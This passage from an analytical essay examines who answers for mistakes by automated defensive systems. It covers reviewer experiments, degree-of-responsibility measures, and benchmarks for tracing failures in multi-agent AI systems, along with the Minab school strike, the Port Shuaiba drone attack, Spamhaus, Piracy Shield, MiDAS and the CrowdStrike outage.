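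Small details of a reviewer's job also affect their decisions. In 2025, Jacob Beck, Stephanie Eckman and colleagues tested how 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions. Reviewers who had to correct each error they flagged were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. The Pentagon's counter-drone memo could similarly lead officers to approve requests they should refuse, because it requires them to explain each refusal in writing.

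The experiment closest to air defence is an older one, published in 2024 by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a human or an AI. People with no experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. If soldiers respond the same way, a short introductory course on AI could make them worse at catching its errors.

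None of these people faced an incoming missile, and most were ordinary members of the public. But their conditions were in some ways easier than a Patriot crew's, because the AI only gave advice, whereas a Patriot in automatic mode fires unless someone stops it. Hawley concluded from his years with the system that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, and that official "positive human control" could mean little more than having someone present at the console.

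### How much control is enough

Accident investigators sometimes use a substitution test, which the psychologist Neil Johnston proposed in the 1990s. They ask whether another person with the same training, in the same position, would probably have done the same. If so, blaming the individual achieves little. The F/A-18 crews do well on this test because operators in three places made the same mistake, although they had influenced one another.

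The test is too lenient on the analyst, because if most analysts trust chatbots, none of them can be blamed for doing so. It would be better to judge analysts by what they could have noticed with reasonable effort in the time available, whether or not most people make that effort.

Operators can measure this before anything goes wrong. Suppose the cyber agency has a duty officer review every suspension before it takes effect. Of 2,000 proposed suspensions in a year, 200 are mistakes. Let *c* be the share of mistakes that the officer stops and *f* the share of correct suspensions that the officer also stops. The officer's real control over mistakes is roughly

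*c* − *f*

An officer who sees only a score of 0.90 and has thirty seconds might stop 10 of the 200 mistakes and 90 of the 1,800 correct suspensions. Both shares are 5 percent, so the difference is zero, and the agency could get the same result by cancelling one suspension in twenty at random. If the same officer has ten minutes and can see the customer's name and the source of each flag, they might stop 150 mistakes and 36 correct suspensions. Those shares are 0.75 and 0.02, so the difference is 0.73.

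The agency could estimate these numbers by slipping invented cases in among the real ones. The results would probably overstate how well officers perform, because officers who expect a test may be more alert and cases as strange as the strangest real ones will be hard to invent. A figure near zero would still be good evidence that the officer's approval is a formality. It would then be unfair to blame the officer for a wrongful suspension, unless the officer had ignored an obvious warning.

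But the director who gave the officer thirty seconds had months to think about that limit, and could have ordered the test or switched the system off. Someone in that position can fairly answer for the error rate and the conditions of review, even without having heard of the hospital. The law of command responsibility follows part of this reasoning, since liability can depend partly on what a commander should have known, but it applies only to crimes.

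The director's control has limits too. If supplier C refuses to show how the scorer combines its flags, the director can't find the fault, but can still decline to use the scorer. A director who uses it anyway accepts a risk of unknown size, and should have to explain why that seemed reasonable.

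## Whether a wrongful neutralization can be traced to its cause

A director who has to explain a wrongful neutralization must first find out what caused it. Lawyers usually start with the but-for test, which counts an act as a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without that act. In a chain of services like the hospital's, every service meets that test, because the account would have stayed open if any one of them had been missing.

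The same but-for test may fail to identify a cause when a shield has redundant detectors. Suppose another shield suspends an account when at least three of its five detectors flag it, and all five wrongly flag a clinic's account. If any one detector had not flagged the account, the other four flags would still have been enough to suspend it. By the but-for test, then, none of the five detectors caused the lockout.

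### Degrees of responsibility

Two computer scientists, Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a measure that handles the second case. They count something as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it after some other things had been different. If *k* is the smallest number of changes needed to create that dependence, the degree of responsibility is

1/(*k* + 1)

Their main example is an election. If a candidate wins 11 to 0, five voters would have to switch sides before any remaining supporter's vote became decisive, so each supporter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6 to 5, every supporter's vote is already decisive, so each has a degree of 1.

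If exactly three of the shield's five detectors raise wrong flags, each of the three has a degree of responsibility of 1, because removing any one flag would have saved the clinic. If four detectors raise wrong flags, another flag must be removed before removing any given detector's flag would save the clinic, so each of the four has a degree of 1/2. If all five do, two others must be removed first, so each has a degree of 1/3.

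Nobody can use these degrees to divide a bill, because they need not add up to 1. Three detectors with a degree of 1 each add up to 3, which is reasonable, since several people can each be fully responsible for the same harm. The operator could also lower the degrees without making the clinic any safer. If it added two more detectors that read the same data and raised the same wrong flag, each detector's degree would fall to 1/5.

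The result also depends on which possible causes the investigator includes. Suppose all five flags came from one stale entry in a shared feed. The entry has a degree of responsibility of 1, because removing it would remove every flag. An investigator who left the feed out of the analysis would find five detectors with a degree of a third each and no cause with a higher one. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that the choice of what to include may not be obvious. In one of their examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Both throws are causes if the analysis includes only the throws, but only Suzy's is a cause if it also includes whose rock hit the bottle.

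Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility, as the degree of responsibility that someone should have expected, given what they knew. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, yet each has a degree of blame of 1/10. If supplier B's staff put the chance that their choice of feed would cause a lockout at 5 percent, their degree of blame would be about 0.05. Chockler and Halpern add that a court may care more about what people should have known. If a careful supplier would have put the chance at 40 percent, the degree of blame by that standard would be 0.4.

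Chockler and Halpern's definition assigns a drunk driver very little blame for killing someone, because the chance of doing so was small. The foreseeability axiom in Tibebu and Shemtaga's impossibility theorem has the same problem. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that they leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, and that moral judgements need both.

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) compares the degree of responsibility with its own measure and raises another objection. Suppose the scorer can bring about a suspension with either of two detectors, but the detectors can't do it without the scorer. In the paper's terms, a part's degree of responsibility depends on the smallest group it could act with. That group has two members for every part, so all three get 1/2, even though the scorer belongs to both groups and each detector to only one. The alternative,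 the Shapley value from game theory, considers every order in which the parts could join and counts how often each one's arrival makes the suspension possible. The scorer's arrival does so in four of the six orders and each detector's in one, which gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. These figures add up to 1, so an insurer could use them to divide a bill, but like the degree of responsibility, they don't show whether anyone was careless.

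The measure has some support from psychology. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that it broadly matches how people allocate responsibility. But it does little to separate the causes in the hospital's case, because the shield had no redundancy. The two flags, the scorer's arithmetic, the committee's threshold and the hospital's decision to move its archive all have a degree of responsibility of 1.

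Most people would still treat the stale entry as more of a cause than the hospital's back-up. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement that takes account of people's habit of picking out whatever was abnormal. It helps here because hospitals move archives all the time. But what counts as abnormal depends partly on what people are supposed to do. The missing check for shared feeds would stand out as the cause if agencies routinely made such checks, but would look like part of the background if none of them did.

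### Experiments on finding the faulty agent

An engineer can trace a mistake through the hospital's five services by hand. Tracing one through a system of cooperating AI agents built on language models is harder, because the log can run to more than a hundred steps of prose. An ordinary program often reports an error where it fails, but *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can fail silently, and that the effects of a bad early decision may appear only many steps later. Researchers have therefore tested whether AI can do the tracing.

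The baseline is Who&When, a benchmark from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). It contains 184 failures from 127 systems whose agents worked together on questions that required web searches, files and code. For each failure, the correct answer is the "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success, and the agent that made it. Three experts spent about 84 hours reading the logs to find these errors. They were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels and settled those by discussion.

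The researchers then gave the logs to a language model, mostly GPT-4o. It named the right agent 53.5 percent of the time when it read the whole log at once. It was best at finding the right step when it read the log one step at a time, but it succeeded only 14.2 percent of the time. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, it almost never found the right step.

The same methods worked better across many failures than on a single one. In the one system where Zhang and colleagues had enough cases to check, all three methods correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often. An operator could use such a result to decide which service to replace, but it wouldn't tell a hospital which service caused the failure on a particular night.

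In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) attributed much of the difficulty to missing information. Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it received, and they judged that this made at least 21 percent of the failures impossible to trace reliably. Their own benchmark has 220 failed runs from three systems and includes every agent's inputs, the system's design and a working copy that investigators can rerun.

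With the full record, an AI investigator identified the right agent in 65.9 percent of cases and the right step in 30.3 percent. Without the inputs and the description of the system, those figures fell to about 54 and 17 percent. Re-running the system raised accuracy on steps to 33.3 percent but hardly changed accuracy on agents. The investigator was given the correct answer to the original task, and did worse without it. Giving it the answer is reasonable for a wrongful neutralization, because investigators usually know that the target was harmless. The experiment is good evidence for keeping hand-over records that include what each service received.

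Chen and colleagues also define the correct answer differently, as the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a later fact-checking agent misses it, they attribute the failure to the fact-checking agent, because until then the system could still have recovered.

The experts behind both benchmarks had to agree on one answer. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) doubt that there always is one. For their benchmark, MP-Bench, three experts independently judged every step of 289 failed runs. Of the steps that at least one expert called a cause of the failure, 16.2 percent were picked by all three and 56.1 percent by only one. Some of the disagreement came from different ideas of how to do the task. An expert who expects the agents to search the web first will see a decision to write code as an error, while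 another will see it as reasonable.

MP-Bench therefore has no single right answer. In and colleagues rank the steps by how many experts picked them, and score a model by how closely its ranking matches the experts', with a maximum of 1. On the hand-built systems, the best single model scored 0.44 on their main measure, compared with 0.13 for random guessing. On the shorter, automatically generated runs, the figures were 0.79 and 0.31.

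In and colleagues conclude that earlier models looked bad at this task because the benchmarks were badly designed. They may be partly right, but their better results may also come from using newer models, running each one three times and giving credit for partial matches. A score of 0.44 is still a long way from the experts' ranking. They also let the experts pick as many steps as they liked, which probably produced more disagreement than asking for the one decisive step would have.

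The most recent of these studies, *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), looks at what happens when one agent uses another's work. In its example, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu are the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart. The next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the final answer repeated the mistake. Simply tracing the answer back to its source would lead to the program, which was right.

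In Guo and colleagues' method, a model first estimates which earlier steps each step relied on. For each step, it then examines up to two of those earlier steps and judges whether the receiving agent used the information faithfully, passed on an existing error or introduced a new one. Finally, it reads the whole log alongside these findings and chooses the decisive error, as Who&When defines it.

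In tests on 1,228 failed runs in five sets, BLADE found the right agent 66.8 percent of the time on average and the right step 57.6 percent of the time. It found the step in up to 80.9 percent of cases from a newer benchmark in which errors were planted, but in only 31.0 percent of failures that had arisen naturally in a hand-built system. Planting an error makes the right answer certain, but it may also make the error easier to spot. A failure caused by a shared feed that nobody noticed for months is probably more like the natural ones.

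Much of the progress since 2025 also seems to come from better models. The model behind BLADE scored 24.1 percent on those natural failures just by reading the whole log at once, whereas GPT-4o had scored 3.5 percent. Guo and colleagues tested only that model, so nobody knows how well the method would work with others.

These definitions would give the hospital different answers. Under Who&When's definition, the detector is at fault, only because its flag came before the classifier's. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, the scorer would be at fault if checking for shared feeds had been its job, but it wasn't. Three experts might each pick a different step. BLADE might find no fault in any single hand-over, since the scorer used each flag exactly as its supplier had promised.

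None of the methods would identify the committee or the people who bought the feed, because the log starts on the night of the lockout and both groups made their decisions months earlier.

### Running the failure again

Most of these right answers come from people who read a finished log and imagined what would have happened if one step had been different. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that investigators can't tell a cause of a failure from something that merely accompanied it just by reading the log. They want investigators to restore the system to its exact state at the relevant moment, change only the suspected cause and run it again.

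It is easy to make mistakes when restoring a system's exact state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, then restored five copies of each. The copies always agreed with one another, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The saved state had left out the system's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers included it, every copy matched the original. The final result was the same in every run, so comparing only the results would have missed the problem. The test involved no AI model, so it shows a risk in the method but doesn't measure how often real investigations go wrong.

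A narrow classifier that does not change in use should be much easier to re-run than a group of agents that message each other. But investigators would need the feed as it was on the night of the lockout, and a supplier that updates its list every hour may not keep old copies. If a service runs on the supplier's own computers, the agency may not be able to repeat its behaviour exactly.

### The school at Minab

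The best-documented recent case of a mistake involving many people and a large software system is an attack. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. People chose and approved the target, so the case can't show what happens when nobody decides, but an AI defence that worked from a list of hostile sites could fail in a similar way.

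Some of the evidence is public. The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that it had its own walls and entrances by 2017, and one from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch.

Central Command, which carried out the strike, used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 data sources to help plan operations. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said AI helped staff process information quickly while humans kept the final say over what to attack, according to The New Indian Express. Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

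A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. It said the United States had not taken every feasible step to confirm that the building was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The mission judged the state as a whole, so it did not have to decide which person or system had failed.

Most of what is known about the inside of the process comes from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's own investigation. In Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, they describe an accumulation of small failures:

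- In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a system that had no connection to the main database for targeting. The database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.
- The administration demanded an overwhelming first assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That left little time to check each one. Preparing lists of proposed targets had once taken hours, but Maven reduced much of the work to minutes.
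- Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag out-of-date information. It isn't clear why they expected this.
- Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 percent. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the school. Such reviews were not compulsory, but they had become routine.

These officials knew the investigation well, but they could share only part of it, and some may have preferred to blame budget cuts or software rather than colleagues. The satellite images support their account of the site, but outsiders can't yet check what they said about the database, the use of Maven or the staff's expectations.

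If the account is accurate, several of these failures probably pass the but-for test. The school would very likely have come off the list if the analyst's remarks had reached the database, or if a reviewer had compared the entry with a recent image. The effect of the staff cuts is less certain, because a review by the civilian-harm team might not have raised doubts about the site.

Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders usually help approve a target. The New Indian Express, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, says that confidence in the military classification stayed high throughout. If the reviewers all relied on one old database entry, their agreement added little evidence beyond the entry itself. The agreement between the hospital's two flags had the same weakness.

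Palantir and Central Command's staff may both be describing their positions honestly. The company thought checking the data was the government's job, and some of the staff thought Maven was doing it. Two people familiar with the contracts said the government has primary responsibility for the data, but that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from the contract.

After the strike, Palantir reportedly added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind each target and flags inconsistencies. Investigators could run it on the February data. If it flagged the school, they would know that an automatic check could have prevented the deaths, but they would still have to decide who should have asked for one.

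### The drone at Port Shuaiba

The next day, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. The attack had put Kuwaiti forces on edge before the three F-15Es were shot down. At the port, the defence failed in the opposite way, by missing a real threat, but investigators still had to find out why.

The Army's report is nearly 400 pages long, and more than 50 of those pages are completely blacked out. The Associated Press obtained it on 2 December 2026. According to the agency's story in The Straits Times, *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), radar did not detect the drone and no alarm sounded. The soldiers had been sheltering in bunkers since seven that morning. At about 9.38 a loudspeaker announced the all-clear, and they took off their helmets and went back to work. The drone came through the roof of their command post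 about twenty minutes later.

The Army concluded that "every effort was made" to prevent casualties. Some soldiers' sworn statements in its own report conflict with that, describing shortcomings and concerns about the port's security. IBTimes UK's *Army Inquiry Recommends No Disciplinary Action Over US Soldiers' Deaths in Kuwait* adds that the unit asked for more protection against drones in the week before the attack and never received it. A complaint by Major Stephen Ramsbottom, who was wounded, alleges that a commanding general heard warnings about drones at least three times and dismissed them. No independent body has tested these allegations.

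Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026) reports that the Army's investigation neither assigned blame nor recommended discipline. An unnamed official said in The Times of Israel's *US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait* that the investigation was meant to establish facts, and that looking for wrongdoing would have required a different kind of investigation.

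There are good reasons to keep finding the cause separate from assigning blame. Air-crash investigators don't assign blame either, partly because witnesses speak more freely when they aren't afraid of punishment. But such an investigation is supposed to explain the cause and recommend changes, and the unredacted parts of the Army's report offer little analysis of what the Army should do differently. "The radar did not detect the drone" describes the failure without explaining it. A fuller answer would cover why the radar missed the drone, what the all-clear was based on and what happened to the request for more protection. It isn't clear whether the Army will investigate possible misconduct separately.

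### What stands in the way

An operator with good records can manage the technical obstacle as long as the services stay narrow. The hospital's shield had five steps that ran in a fixed order and passed numbers to one another, and an engineer could repeat each step. If the agency replaced those services with general-purpose agents, tracing would become much less reliable. Even BLADE missed the decisive step in about two-thirds of the natural failures of one hand-built system.

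Secrecy is a bigger obstacle for victims and the public. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school in Iran, and officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for months. Yet The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that senior officials wanted to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military had also delayed an intelligence review related to the strike.

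A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of finishing it. That may not achieve much if the Pentagon can keep calling the investigation unfinished, as it was still doing in October. A deadline counted from the date of the strike would be harder to avoid.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing every address an agency's defence monitors would help attackers, and suppliers have trade secrets to protect. These concerns justify having a judge or an independent inspector read the records in private, but not leaving the operator as the only body that knows what happened.

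The lack of a single cause is a different kind of obstacle, because better records and more openness won't remove it. The officials who described the Minab investigation could name several causes, and an engineer could list the hospital's in an afternoon. It is harder to choose a single cause from the list, because several may be equally responsible, and even experts with a complete log can disagree about which step mattered most. To choose, investigators have to know who was supposed to check what, and they will find that in contracts and job descriptions, if anyone wrote it down.

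## Whether mistakes are put right when no one decided

The hospital needs its records back long before any investigator can explain why it lost them. It can often get them back, because an operator can undo a wrong act without understanding its cause. A duty officer who heard that the shield had suspended a hospital's account could reopen it in a minute and wait until morning to look into the shared feed.

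Most of the delay comes before and after the decision. Suppose a locked-out hospital spends an hour ruling out a fault in its own equipment, 44 hours finding the office that can help, ten minutes waiting for a decision and three hours getting its systems running again. The lockout lasts about two days, and making the decision twice as fast would save only five minutes.

Four real systems lost time at different stages of correcting mistakes. Two, an email blocklist and an Italian anti-piracy platform, depend on many independent organisations. The third was a fraud detector run by one American state agency. The fourth, a security program with a single author, is a useful contrast.

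### Spamhaus and e360

Email providers block much junk mail by checking lists of the internet addresses that send it. Some of the best-known lists come from the Spamhaus Project, a non-profit. Spamhaus sets the criteria for its lists, but each provider decides whether to use them. Judge Hamilton pointed out in *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project* (2011) that Spamhaus itself blocked no email. If enough providers use a list, a company on it can lose much of its audience without anyone having decided that it should.

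Spamhaus put e360, David Linhardt's marketing company near Chicago, on a register of senders excluded by at least three internet providers for breaking their terms. According to Judge Ripple (2007), in *e360 Insight v. The Spamhaus Project*, e360 claimed that no provider had ever excluded it and that it stayed on the register even after telling Spamhaus of the mistake. Ripple dated the listing to December 2003, but the trial judge later wrote that it began in 2006.

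e360 sued in 2006. Spamhaus filed an answer, then withdrew it and stopped defending the case, although the judge warned that it was certain to lose. That September he awarded e360 $11,715,000, the full amount in Linhardt's sworn statement, and ordered Spamhaus to take the company off its register.

e360 soon complained that Spamhaus was ignoring the order, and asked for the suspension of its domain name. Kocoras (2006), in *e360 Insight vs. The Spamhaus Project*, refused. The two organisations that could have suspended the name were not parties to the case, and doing so would have cut off everything lawful that Spamhaus did online. (The Nevada court that handed No-IP's domains to Microsoft eight years later was less cautious.)

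In 2007 the appeal court upheld the finding of liability but cancelled the damages and the order. Judge Ripple explained that Spamhaus's failure to defend itself established only that the listing had been false when Spamhaus made it. Spamhaus could still list e360 again on new evidence.

A trial on the damages followed in 2010, two years after e360 closed. Linhardt's estimate of his losses had risen to $135 million before the trial, was $122 million when it began and fell to $30 million by the closing arguments. But Kocoras (2010), in *e360 Insight, LLC et al v. Spamhaus Project, The*, found that e360 had made less than $332,000 in profit in total.

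The judge also found a basic error in how Linhardt had counted blocked messages. Linhardt assumed that if a provider returned even one error message mentioning Spamhaus in a year, it had blocked every e360 message that year. But in 2006, recipients at 19 of the 100 providers on his list received his advertisements and clicked on them. Those 19 providers held about 42 million of the 71 million accounts in e360's active records.

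Kocoras awarded e360 $27,002. In 2011 Hamilton's court reduced the award to $3, one dollar for each claim, because e360 had proved lost revenue but not lost profit.

Having so many independent blockers reduced the harm to e360, because many messages still got through. It also made the harm difficult to measure, because Spamhaus gave the list away without recording who used it. Hamilton thought it very unlikely that anyone at Spamhaus knew how many of e360's messages providers had blocked. Still, e360 lost mainly through its own conduct. It missed deadlines and produced sixteen new witnesses at the last moment, and Hamilton wrote that a party can turn certain victory into defeat this way.

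No court examined whether e360 sent spam. Spamhaus (2011) still called Linhardt a spam sender when it announced the result, and a proper defence might well have succeeded, because American law gives makers of filters broad immunity. So this may not have been a wrongful neutralization.

Spamhaus can reverse a listing quickly. Its *Frequently asked questions* explains that Spamhaus rebuilds its main blocklist every five minutes, so providers that consult the live list should start accepting a sender's mail soon after the sender is removed. Removal is free, but the sender's internet provider has to request it, and Spamhaus alone decides. A sender who says that Spamhaus has made a mistake must therefore persuade Spamhaus, or go to court as e360 did.

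### Piracy Shield

Italy set up Piracy Shield to stop illegal streams of football matches while the matches are being played. A law of July 2023 lets approved rights holders report an internet address or domain name through an online platform, and internet providers must block it within 30 minutes. *90th Minute*, by Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues, explains that rights holders submit evidence with each report. The platform stores the evidence, but neither the providers nor AGCOM, the communications regulator, checks it before the block takes effect. The law makes the rights holder responsible for the report's accuracy.

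When the platform opened in February 2024, the owner of a blocked site had no procedure for getting it unblocked. Within the platform's first month, providers blocked an address belonging to Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages for many sites. More than 40,000 websites became unreachable from Italy, because unrelated sites often share one address.

On Saturday 19 October 2024, at 18:56, a rights holder reported a domain name that Google Drive depends on. Providers blocked it, and Italians lost access to Drive and YouTube for several hours. Punto Informatico's *Cloudflare vs AGCOM* gives Cloudflare's figure of over 12 hours for Drive. Some users had trouble throughout the next day because their providers' systems had stored the blocked result.

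The report came from DAZN, a company that streams Italian football. Four days after the block, AGCOM formally warned DAZN to take the greatest care with its reports and evidence, and reserved the right to take further action if it didn't (*Diffida a DAZN e richiamo a tutti i soggetti obbligati*, 2024). TorrentFreak's *Google Victim Blamed For Piracy Shield Blunder, Warning Over Infiltration Risk* reports that Massimiliano Capitanio, an AGCOM commissioner, also criticised Google. He said that if Google had registered with the platform, its addresses could have gone on a national list of things never to block.

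Such a list is a good precaution, and a shield over cloud accounts ought to have one that includes every hospital. But it does little for a small business that has never heard of Piracy Shield. A small business also has much less chance than Google of getting a mistaken block removed. Since October 2024 the owner of a blocked site has been able to ask AGCOM to lift the block, with a time limit of five days, by showing that nothing illegal is happening on the site. But the owner must first know about the block. AGCOM does not publish its list of blocks and has reportedly refused several requests for it. In 2025 it opened a website where people can check one address at a time, which helps only those who already suspect a block.

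Users who try to reach a blocked site are supposed to see a page that explains why. According to TorrentFreak's *Piracy Shield Crisis Erupts as AGCOM Board Member Slams Huge Toll*, network operators call it "inception blocking" when that page's address also ends up on the blocklist.

Sommese and colleagues measured the damage using a copy of the list leaked online. The leaker described the data as random, so the researchers checked it against AGCOM's website and the records of an Italian internet provider, and the entries matched. On 4 June 2025, 10,766 of 10,918 internet addresses (98.6 percent) were still blocked. The blocking had harmed hundreds of legitimate websites. The addresses still blocked included 94 connected with Akamai, another large delivery company, and 47 in a range belonging to an Iranian educational network, which had probably leased them out.

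Many of the blocked addresses may have served only pirated football, so the 98.6 percent figure doesn't mean that the blocks were mistakes. But pirates often lease an address briefly and move on, so the next user can inherit a block it did nothing to cause. The stale entry affected the hospital's back-up site in the same way.

A larger share of the blocks on domain names, 55.8 percent, had ended. Most of these blocks dated from early 2024. The platform could hold only 18,000 names at first, and the researchers suggest that AGCOM probably released old ones to make room. If so, AGCOM unblocked more names to free up space than to correct mistakes.

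Cloudflare refused to take part in the system. In January 2026 AGCOM fined it about €14 million, or 1 percent of its worldwide turnover, for failing to block what it had been told to block. According to *Italy* (Pekic, 2026), the system had by then disabled more than 65,000 domain names and about 14,000 internet addresses. Tom Leighton, who runs Akamai, defended the policy and said piracy means money for criminals and has nothing to do with free speech.

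In *Standing up for the open Internet*, Nemeroff and Terrell defend Cloudflare's position, complaining that private companies decide what to block, that a site's owner can't object beforehand, and that there is no effective redress afterwards. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in the dispute, but its refusal, for which it received a large fine, is also a rare example of an organisation in an automated chain declining to pass on an order.

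In December 2025 an Italian court ordered AGCOM to give Cloudflare its records of the blocks, but Cloudflare said in March that it had received nothing. On 17 July 2026 the regional administrative court in Rome rejected all of Cloudflare's challenges and upheld the fine. According to Punto Informatico's *Prima vittoria di AGCOM*, Cloudflare had argued, among other things, that AGCOM never verified whether the reports it received were reliable, and the company promised to appeal to the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court. In a statement carried by Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Piracy Shield*, Cloudflare said the scheme conflicts with EU law.

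### MiDAS

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a system called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. MiDAS compared claimants' statements with employers' reports, and issued a finding of fraud if the two didn't match and the claimant failed to explain why.

Some mismatches came from the agency's own arithmetic. Employers report wages by the quarter, and the system could spread those wages evenly over the weeks. Suppose someone earns $8,000 in the first eight weeks of a thirteen-week quarter, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other five. Spread over thirteen weeks, the wages come to about $615 a week. The claimant truthfully reported earning nothing in the last five weeks, but appears to have hidden about $615 in each.

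The agency then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that the person had stopped checking after finding work. Anyone who didn't reply within ten days could automatically receive a finding of fraud. The penalty was four times the disputed benefits, on top of repayment and interest. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, but many first learned of the accusation after that deadline, when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages, and some went bankrupt.

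The agency stopped issuing fully automatic findings in August 2015, after 22 months. It first reviewed about 22,000 of them and found that 93 percent were wrong. A federal lawsuit, which the state settled in early 2017, required it to finish the review. Over the whole period, the software alone had made about 40,000 findings of fraud, and 85 percent were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,600, and 44 percent of those were wrong. The error rate was much lower when staff were involved, though still very high, and the agency may have sent them different kinds of case.

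The agency refunded about $21 million. In 2015 claimants sued it in state court for compensation for the rest of the harm. The agency argued that they had missed the six-month deadline for giving notice of a claim. In 2019 Michigan's Supreme Court held that the deadline ran from the day the state took their money rather than the day it sent the accusation, so people who had given notice within six months of the seizure could continue their claims. In 2022 the court ruled by four votes to three that they could claim damages for a breach of the state constitution. The state agreed that October to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than ten years after the first false findings.

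Other claimants sued agency officials and three companies in federal court. FAST Enterprises had built MiDAS, CSG Government Solutions had helped to manage the project, and SAS Institute had supplied fraud-detection software. A federal appeals court refused the officials immunity in 2019 but granted it in 2023, after the parties had gathered their evidence. The state alone paid the $20 million, because the suit that led to it named only the agency.

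### CrowdStrike's update

CrowdStrike sells a program called Falcon that runs deep inside a computer's operating system and watches for attacks. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent Windows computers a small file with new instructions on what Falcon should look for. The instructions referred to 21 pieces of data, but Falcon supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing one, Windows crashed. A fault in CrowdStrike's checking software had let the file pass, and the company had sent it to all customers at once instead of trying it on a few first.

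CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later. By then it had disabled about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate, in hospitals, banks, airports and elsewhere. Falcon was supposed to protect these machines, and nobody had classified them as threats.

Withdrawing the file did little for computers that had already crashed, since many could not stay running long enough to receive the correction. Someone often had to start the machine in a special mode and delete the file by hand, and an encrypted disk also required a recovery key. Ten days after the update, CrowdStrike said that about 99 percent of its Windows customers' machines were back online. It published a full explanation in early August and has since released such files in stages and given customers more control over when they arrive.

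CrowdStrike accepted responsibility for the outage from the start but has disputed how much it owes. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and sued CrowdStrike in Georgia in October 2024, claiming losses of more than $500 million. CrowdStrike blamed Delta's slow recovery on the airline's own systems and pointed to the limit on liability in their contract. In May 2025 a judge let most of Delta's case go ahead. In June 2025 a federal judge in Texas dismissed a suit by air passengers against CrowdStrike because an airline deregulation law blocked their claims.

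### Comparing the corrections

The table sets out the same facts for each system.

| | Spamhaus and e360 | Piracy Shield | MiDAS | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the rule | Spamhaus set the criteria, and each provider chose to use the list | Parliament and AGCOM, with rights holders naming the targets | The agency, with three vendors | CrowdStrike |
| Who carried it out | Many independent email providers | Italy's internet providers | The agency's software, then its debt collectors | Falcon, on customers' computers |
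| How victims learned of it | Error messages from some providers | Google's service visibly failed, but small sites often had no notice | Messages in unused accounts, then seized money | Their computers crashed |
| Who could reverse it | Spamhaus | AGCOM | The agency, or a judge on appeal | CrowdStrike, then each customer's technicians |
| How long reversal took | e360 was still listed in 2007 | Hours for Google Drive, and many months for some legitimate sites | About two to four years | 78 minutes to withdraw the file, and about ten days for most machines |
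| What remedy followed | $3 | A warning to DAZN | About $21 million in refunds and a $20 million settlement | Technical help, while Delta's claim went to court |

The number of organisations involved did not determine how quickly these mistakes were corrected. In the MiDAS case, one agency made the accusations, held the money and could cancel any finding, yet it took years to correct its mistakes. The Google Drive block involved a streaming company, a regulator and internet providers across the country, and ended within a day.

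A comparison within Piracy Shield is more informative, because the organisations and the rules stay the same. Google got its service back in hours, while some small sites remained unreachable for months. The number of organisations involved can't explain that difference. Part of the reason may be that nobody at Google could have missed the failure of Drive on a Saturday night, whereas the owner of a small site might notice only fewer Italian visitors. But Google was famous and the outage inconvenienced much of the country, which may also have sped up the repair.

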